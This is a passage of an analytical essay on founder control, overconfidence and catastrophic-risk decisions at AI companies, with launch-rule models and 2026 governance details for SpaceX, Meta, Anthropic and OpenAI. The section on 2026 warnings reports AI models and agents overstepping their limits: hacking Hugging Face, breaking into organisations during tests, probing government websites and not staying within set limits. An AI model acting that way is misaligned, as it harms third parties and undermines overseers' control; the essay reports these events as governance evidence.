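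Some successful leaders have invited opposition. Mukunda cites Andy Grove, who ran Intel and expected colleagues to confront problems openly and quickly, and Alan Mulally, who asked people at Ford to tell him when he broke his own rules for working together. Galasso and Simcoe class Grove as overconfident because of how long he kept his stock options, so a leader can apparently be overconfident on that measure and still want to hear objections. A controlling founder can also invite opposition, but the other shareholders can't make the founder keep doing so.

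## When the possible loss is catastrophic

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, but an accident with a very dangerous technology could cause other people losses a hundred times as large. Those people usually have no votes in the company, so they depend on its leader to judge the danger correctly and to care about it.

### A launch rule

Suppose a launch will bring a gain *G*, with a chance *p* of a disaster that would cost everyone together *L*. Society should go ahead only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, the average loss. The leader goes ahead if

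*G* > *b* × *p* × *s* × *L*.

Here *s* is the share of the loss that she counts, and *b* is her bias, which is 1 if she judges the danger correctly and 0.5 if she thinks the disaster is half as likely as it is. The highest chance of disaster she will accept is therefore *G* / (*b* × *s* × *L*).

Suppose the gain is $10 billion and the disaster would cost $10 trillion, less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. If the company is worth $100 billion and its leader counts only what the company can lose, *s* is 0.01.

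| Leader | Highest chance of disaster she accepts |
|---|---|
| Judges the danger correctly, counts everyone's loss | 0.1% |
| Underrates the danger by half, counts everyone's loss | 0.2% |
| Judges the danger correctly, counts only the company's loss | 10% |
| Underrates the danger by half, counts only the company's loss | 20% |

Correcting the bias matters most for a leader who counts everyone's loss, because she will then follow exactly the rule society should use. A leader who counts only the company's loss would still accept 100 times too much danger after the correction. If the chance of disaster is 3%, she will launch whether or not she is biased, and the launch will cost society $290 billion on average. Correcting her bias changes her decision only if the chance of disaster is between 10% and 20%, though stopping a launch that dangerous would be worth a great deal.

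As at the banks before 2008, owning more of the company would not reliably make the CEO more careful, because her share of the gain would grow along with her share of the company's loss.

A leader can underestimate the danger without being unusually optimistic. Suppose her engineers think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average risk is 0.109%, slightly too high to launch. An overprecise leader, who is sure the risk is 0.01%, will calculate an expected loss of $1 billion instead of $10.9 billion and launch.

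*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly divides the decision to release a dangerous AI system into the decision-makers' beliefs and the costs and benefits they count. Fear of harm to themselves or people they love may also hold them back, so a disaster that would reach the leader could raise *s* well above the company's share. But this fear works only on leaders who think the disaster could happen, and it did not stop Stockton Rush from piloting Titan himself.

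Economists' models also suggest that companies move too fast when they count only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach this result for technologies that some industries may be unable to abandon after something goes wrong. In the model from *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the risk of a security breach can make a company use less AI than it otherwise would, but it may still use more than is best for everyone because outsiders bear part of the loss.

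Acemoglu and Lensman show that separate taxes for each industry could correct this, and suggest that a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries may help where such taxes are impractical. Making the company pay afterwards would not be enough, since a company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $10 trillion in damage.

### When any one of several leaders can act

When several leaders can each act alone, they will act too often, even if they are unbiased and count everyone's losses. The leader who most overestimates the value of an act carries it out, and everyone bears the result. This problem resembles the winner's curse, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call it the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

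Suppose an act is truly worth −1, and each judge's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A judge acts if her estimate is above zero, which happens 16% of the time. If any one of five independent judges can act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With ten judges it is 82%.

Overconfidence makes this much worse. If every judge overrates the act by half a unit on average, a single judge acts 31% of the time, and at least one judge in a group of five acts 84% of the time.

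Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

A vote makes such mistakes rarer. If two of three independent judges must agree, the act worth −1 goes ahead only about 7% of the time. The judges also approve a good act, worth +1, 93% of the time, compared with 84% for a single judge. However, if five companies each hold such a vote and any of them can act alone, there is a 30% chance that at least one will. Good boards inside the companies would halve the danger in this example, but only an agreement among the companies could reduce it to the level of a single vote.

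Giving every judge a veto creates the opposite problem. If any of five judges can block the act worth +1, it goes ahead only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend a majority vote, or other rules that make one person less likely to force an act through or block it.

Judges who cannot meet can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In an example where acts are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a judge should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when there are two judges, or above 1 when there are four. A leader who trusts her own estimate completely will see no reason to make this correction, like Roll's bidder who ignores the market's lower price.

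### Judges who share the same beliefs

The vote works because the judges are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose instead that half the variance in each judge's error comes from something all three share, such as the same misleading test.

| Who decides | How often the act worth −1 goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Any one of five independent judges | 58% |
| One judge | 16% |
| Two of three judges with identical beliefs | 16% |
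| Two of three judges who share half the variance in their errors | 12% |
| Two of three independent judges | 7% |

Adding judges helps only a little when their errors are correlated. A thousand judges who share half the variance in their errors would approve the act about 8% of the time, which is worse than three independent judges. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the correlation between members' votes is γ, the committee's vote is never steadier than that of 1/γ independent voters, however many members it has. A committee whose votes have a correlation of 0.5 is therefore no steadier than two independent voters.

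Even a consistent majority can be wrong if the judges share a bias. For example, if all three overrate the act by one unit on average, each approves it half the time, and so does the majority.

A director who tends to notice different problems from her colleagues can be worth having even if she knows less than they do. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's result that a majority can become more accurate when different groups tend to make opposite mistakes, even if some voters are poorly informed. A founder who appoints people who already share her view of the danger loses this benefit. Even with a large, capable board that votes on everything, she may be little safer than if she had decided alone.

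### Racing a rival

Leaders may also launch because they expect someone else to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, if a disaster would hurt every racer equally no matter who caused it, its size does not affect any racer's decision about whether to go first.

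Overplacement can make a leader hurry more when the possible disaster is bigger. Suppose a leader who counts everyone's losses thinks a rival's launch would have a 3% chance of disaster and hers only 2%. If one of them is certain to launch, she believes that going first saves $100 billion on average when the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and $1 trillion when it would cost $100 trillion. If her launch is actually as dangerous as her rival's, going first saves nothing, and both lose time they could have spent making the technology safer.

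### Learning without a second trial

Leaders who run many small projects can correct their bias by watching how often they fail. A leader whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe has only successes to learn from, and these are weak evidence about the risk. Suppose she thinks a launch is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.01% chance of disaster. After twenty safe launches, she should still think there is a 45% chance that the risk is 1%.

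A CEO should learn more from a near miss than from a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss that only luck kept from being a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In later studies, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimates of the chance of failure.

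Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. This means that leaders often have a warning they could use, though not that most near misses lead to disasters. Near misses don't always make people complacent. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when they prompt people to act instead.

The leader's attitude seems to matter. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA kept better records of near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of its projects. NASA was recording few near misses when it launched the space shuttle Columbia on its last flight.

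Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch rockets, satellites and shuttles learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual method in such research finds learning even in simulated data that contains none. Better tests on liver transplants found no direct evidence that failures taught anything. So even leaders who survive their failures may not learn much from them.

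Spreading a technology slowly gives everyone more time to learn whether it is dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one causes a disaster at a rate of about 10% a year. Ten years without a disaster would lower the chance that it is dangerous to 27%. In the model, it is therefore best to adopt the technology in a few industries first and speed up later. This limits the damage if a disaster hits only the industries that use the technology, but it helps much less if a single launch could harm everyone.

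### The cost of waiting

The launch rule counts only the company's gain as a benefit, but Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that innovators usually have too little incentive to innovate and that overly strict regulation makes this worse. Suppose the launch would produce $200 billion in total benefits, of which the company keeps $10 billion. Society should then accept up to a 2% chance of disaster instead of 0.1%. The biased leader who counts only the company's loss still accepts 20%, which is ten times too high instead of 200 times. If the total benefits were more than $2 trillion, she would be too cautious.

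Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the benefits of AI far more capable than people could be large enough to justify a high risk of catastrophe. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest risk that would still raise life expectancy would be about 33%.

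Bostrom finds that if research gradually makes the launch safer, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. His calculation leaves out people who have not yet been born. It would also support killing 96% of people to give the rest 1,400 years of life, which few would accept. Because it depends so heavily on the promised benefit, a leader who overrates her technology could use it to justify almost any danger.

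*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers humanity's long-term survival instead. If a successful launch would end all other threats to humanity, the greatest risk worth taking is

*d* / (*d* + *r*),

where *d* is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the danger of launching. If *d* is 0.1% and *r* is 10%, the limit is about 1%. A government that cares only about its own survival, and sees a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, would accept about 9%.

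Safety research can therefore backfire when leaders accept too much danger. Suppose it cuts the chance of disaster from 12% to 8%. Under the launch rule, a leader who judges the risk accurately but counts only the company's loss would refuse to launch at 12% and agree to launch at 8%. The launch raises society's average loss from zero to $790 billion.

Preventing people from acting alone also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now consider progress, though they think people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face enough pressure to conform. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a false warning of an American missile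 attack. Neither example is a good argument for letting one person launch something that might kill millions, because handwashing could do little harm even if Semmelweis was wrong, and Petrov prevented a dangerous act instead of starting one.

A leader may also overrate the danger. If she thinks disaster is twice as likely as it is and counts everyone's loss, she will refuse any launch with an actual risk above 0.05%. Refusing one with a risk of 0.07% costs society $3 billion on average. Under the launch rule, excessive caution can cost at most the $10 billion gain, while excessive boldness can cost trillions. But the rule considers only the average loss, and many people would pay more than that to avoid a catastrophe. Others would give more weight to the benefits, especially if the technology could cure diseases that are killing people now.

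## What the research predicts about founders of AI companies

Four American companies that build advanced AI give their founders very different amounts of control. SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2026 and then went public. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Anthropic, which makes Claude, went public in November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still belongs to private investors, its employees and a non-profit foundation.

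### Who can overrule whom

This is how control stood in December 2026.

| Company | Founders' votes | Who chooses most of the directors |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk has about 85% | Musk |
| Meta | Zuckerberg has about 61% | Zuckerberg |
| Anthropic | Seven founders share 50.1% on general matters | A trust |
| OpenAI | Too few to choose the directors | The foundation, which appoints all of them |

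SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, leaves Musk's percentage blank. The 85% figure comes from Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. According to the filing, holders of the ten-vote shares elect most of the board, so Musk would keep that power even if he lost his overall majority, as long as he held most of the ten-vote shares. The other directors include SpaceX's president, a longtime Tesla director and an investor whose firm owns 7.3% of the company, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*.

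Meta's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists 2,196 million shares with one vote each and 342 million with ten votes each. The ten-vote shares are 13.5% of all shares and carry 61% of the votes. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes at 60.6%.

In October 2026 Meta's board approved a plan to issue shareholders one non-voting share for each share they held, which would let Zuckerberg sell the new shares without losing votes. Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*, which relays a Bloomberg report, counts ten lawsuits against the plan. Meta has agreed not to issue the shares until after a trial that starts in April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Meta dropped a similar plan in 2017 after a legal challenge. Courts can evidently stop a founder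 from changing the terms of his control, but they would rarely question his choice of which AI to build.

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders gets a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors.

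The trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders' share decides the other three, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Any four founders can direct the share. If they cannot agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share has no fixed expiry date. The founders added it late, and it was not in the first draft of the filing, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

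The seven founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, based on Lichtenberg's figures for the company's size and the founders' holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they give away 80% of that, as they have pledged, they would keep about 2% of the company, but their controlling share would still carry 50.1% of the votes.

It is unclear how much the trust can restrain the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, found nothing in the filing that requires the company to ask the board before releasing a dangerous model.

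OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the business and, according to the legal site Mondaq, has the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that the company has since filed confidentially to sell shares, so the public could not check whether the terms would survive.

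The committee also depends on people close to the business, because many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in.

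### Fearing the technology and trusting oneself

Musk, Altman and Amodei have all said publicly that AI could be very dangerous, so it would be odd to accuse them of simply ignoring the danger. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has said that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's filing for investors plays down the danger, but the filing still mentions catastrophic risks to humanity.

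A founder can take the danger seriously and still be wrong about who should handle it. Suppose she thinks that if she stays out, her rivals will build a very powerful AI with a 10% chance of disaster. If she joins the race, everyone hurries, and a rival's chance of disaster rises to 12%. She thinks she has an even chance of finishing first, and that her own company's chance of disaster would be only 4%. She therefore expects her entry to cut the overall danger from 10% to 8%. If her company is really no safer than the others, her entry raises it to 12%. Her entry lowers the danger only if her company's actual chance of disaster is below 8%.

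When someone founds an AI company after deciding that others will be careless, her mistake, if she makes one, is overplacement. The market-entry experiments give some reason to expect it, because she has selected herself much as the quiz volunteers did. If the leaders of all four companies each believed that theirs was the safest, at least three of them would be wrong.

Anthropic is the clearest case because its founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, also refused a merger with OpenAI in November 2023. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the filing's claim that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also says that Anthropic has a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment"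 where progress in AI and in safety reinforce each other.

Companies praise themselves when they sell shares, so this wording is weak evidence about what the founders believe. The claim that capability and safety reinforce each other matters more. A leader who believes it will expect a pause to reduce safety as well as revenue, and will be slower to pause. The claim may be partly true, since researchers probably need advanced models to find out how advanced models fail. But it also suits the company, so people who believe it should check it with someone who has nothing to gain.

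The founders of Anthropic could be wrong about their own merits even if none of them is vain. Some of the seven have known each other for more than ten years, and they left OpenAI as a group and have stayed together since. Critics of such arrangements worry about groupthink, in which members of a close group stop questioning their shared beliefs. A vote among the seven adds little if they all learned to think about the danger in the same conversations.

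Still, seven people can disagree, whereas Musk at SpaceX doesn't need anyone's agreement. The trust should also bring in different views. Its four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government. None of them is best known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than a safety body. The founders also helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

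### The founders' case for control

The founders argue that someone has to be able to refuse money. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Musk's offer, even if they had distrusted him, because it was so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than money, and founders with a majority of votes can block a sale that shareholders want.

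According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, Anthropic also refused a powerful customer in 2026, when the Trump administration wanted it to remove guardrails from its AI, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's leaders accepted harm to the company for a principle, but the founders' controlling share can't have made the refusal possible because it didn't exist yet.

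Investors have done well under such structures too. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whom Lichtenberg cites, found that American technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed comparable shares by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because strong companies can demand better terms for their founders, and the figures measure only shareholder returns.

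Altman also supports the opposite case. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports his view that AI should not be controlled by a handful of companies or governments. That view doesn't settle who should control the few companies building AI now.

### Five predictions

Research on overconfident chief executives, founders and power leads to five predictions about an overconfident founder with voting control. Nobody has measured how overconfident the leaders of these four companies are, so the predictions apply only if those leaders resemble the founders and executives studied.

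| Prediction | Main support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faster and larger bets | Overconfident chief executives buy more companies, and founders spend more on research and equipment than their successors | Fairly strong |
| Weak response to warnings | Overconfident executives learn less from missed forecasts, and people who feel powerful give less weight to advice | Moderate, and nobody has tested it on controlling founders |
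| Little restraint from eager investors | A model of share sales, with some support from how executives paid for acquisitions | Suggestive |
| More spread in outcomes | Narcissists' companies had better best years and worse worst years, and founders' shares were more volatile | Moderate |
| More innovation | Companies run by overconfident chief executives or founders had more highly cited patents | Fairly strong for patents, unknown for safety |

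AI companies are making large bets. SpaceX's capital spending on AI rose from $5.6 billion to $12.7 billion in 2025, and the company went from a $791 million profit to a $4.9 billion loss, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion, including future leases that *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts at $417 billion. That $800 billion equals about twelve years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But revenue that quarter was 45% higher than in the previous one, so the bet may turn out to be sensible.

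None of this distinguishes founders from other chief executives, because TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes Microsoft, which has a hired chief executive, as racing for dominance in AI too. The research predicts that a founder would spend more than a hired executive in the same position, but nobody can observe that comparison.

Investors have also been enthusiastic. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Its filing states that buyers of ordinary shares generally can't affect any shareholder vote, yet Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors this hopeful are unlikely to restrain a leader. Even if they are right about the profits, they may have no reason to care about harm to other people.

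It is too early to test the predictions about innovation and the spread of results. All four companies are producing new systems quickly, and none has yet failed or succeeded in a way that would show how widely their results can differ.

### Warnings and pauses in 2026

Two events in July were a harder test of how leaders treat warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

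Both companies stopped some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

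This conduct counts against a simple version of the second prediction, because a leader who ignores all warnings would not shelve a flagship product. But the pauses followed actual events, some of them at other organisations, and governments were watching. Even Stockton Rush acted once a crack was visible in Titan's hull. A better test is how a company treats a warning before anything has gone wrong.

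In one example from February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety plan, and therefore California law, when it released a coding model. The group's founder told Fortune that the law requires little more than choosing a voluntary plan and being honest about it. The allegation comes from a critic, and an investigation would have to show whether it is true.

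OpenAI also has the least founder control of the four companies, so its pauses are weak evidence of how controlling founders behave. The evidence from Meta is more direct but mixed. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed an AI model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. But Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before it agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion, according to The Straits Times.

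One human rights proposal at Meta in 2025 won more than 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg, according to a calculation by shareholders who backed it. The figure appears in a filing published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors who press companies on social issues. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg have only about 39% of the votes, so this support came to about 18% of the total. A hired chief executive would have reason to worry about his job if nearly half of the independent votes went against him. Zuckerberg had no such reason, because he holds the rest of the votes. He may have resisted the proposal to protect profits, not because he misjudged the harm.

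### Slowing down together and alone

In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for external evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed and Musk posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

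Three kinds of leader would act this way. One correctly believes that a pause by a single company would only let less careful rivals catch up. Another is sincerely mistaken about how careless those rivals are. A third only wants to keep her revenue. Their public statements would sound alike, so we can't use them to distinguish between the three.

We can learn a little more from their actions. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, or $45 billion, for computing power, according to Semafor. A company that thought its rivals' AI was much more dangerous than its own would be reluctant to send one of them that much money. Anthropic may have judged that it needed the computers more than SpaceX needed the cash, but in that case commercial need outweighed its worry about rivals.

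The evaluators could help separate the explanations by comparing companies and publishing the results. A leader who believes her company is the safest should welcome such a comparison. An overconfident leader might also welcome it at first, but change her mind after seeing the results.

OpenAI lobbied against California's AI safety law in 2025 and asked for stricter rules after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune quotes an expert who thinks stricter rules would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, if a law binds every company, none can use the excuse that a pause would only help a rival.

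### The dismissal that lasted four days

A board can dismiss a founder and still fail to keep him out, as happened at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its directors fired Altman, a co-founder, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He had no voting control, and the directors had no duty to maximise profits. But Microsoft, the main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capital funds and employees whose shares would have lost much of their value. Four days later OpenAI agreed to bring him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about AI safety.

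Supporters of founder control can fairly use this as evidence that investors will push an AI company to keep going whatever its directors decide. Critics can fairly use it too, because a founder without special voting rights was almost impossible to remove. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they needed the company's money and staff to stay afterward, and most of the staff backed him.

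The same problem could affect any of the newer arrangements. OpenAI's foundation could dismiss the company's directors and its safety committee could halt a release, but employees with valuable shares could threaten to leave again. Anthropic's general counsel told worried clients in 2023 that the same thing could not happen there. Nobody knows whether that is true, because Anthropic's trust has never had to overrule a founder on something that mattered to investors.

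Each structure corrects a different part of the launch rule. Ordinary investors may notice that a founder is too hopeful about profits, but, like the banks' shareholders before 2008, they would bear few of the losses from a disaster. A founder who truly counts everyone's losses fixes that problem, but her own errors about the danger remain uncorrected. OpenAI's agreements attempt to fix both problems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety, while the committee checks their judgement. This is probably the best of the four designs on paper, but it also depends most on people being willing to use it against colleagues, investors and staff.

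### What does not carry over

Four companies are far too few to test statistically whether founder control makes serious accidents more likely. Suppose it doubled a company's yearly chance of a serious accident from 5% to 10%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 430 yearly observations of companies with founder control and another 430 of companies without it. Collecting all of these observations from four companies would take more than 200 years.

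The four are also survivors, since founders whose AI companies ran out of money or were sold to bigger ones are not among them. Their record of being right about AI's progress will make them look like good judges of everything else. They may be good at predicting what their systems will be able to do, because they have made such predictions and seen the results, but they have had no such practice at predicting catastrophes.

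The usual measures of overconfidence hardly work on founders of AI companies. SpaceX paid Musk a salary of $54,080 in 2025, so he would score very low on the cash-pay part of the narcissism index. One of his share awards depends on a colony of a million people on Mars, which shows that the board approves of his ambitions but doesn't show how likely he thinks they are to succeed. Anthropic's founders are each selling about 1.4% of their shares in the offering, which is too little to reveal much about what they think the shares are worth. If Meta issues its non-voting shares, Zuckerberg's wish to keep control would no longer affect his sales. But Dina (2026) points out in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* that he could use the money to pay a proposed wealth tax, so even those sales might not reveal anything about his confidence.

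Nearly all the research measures results by shareholder value. The founders of an AI company could have an excellent record by that standard for years while running a small risk each year of a disaster that would mostly hurt people who own no shares.
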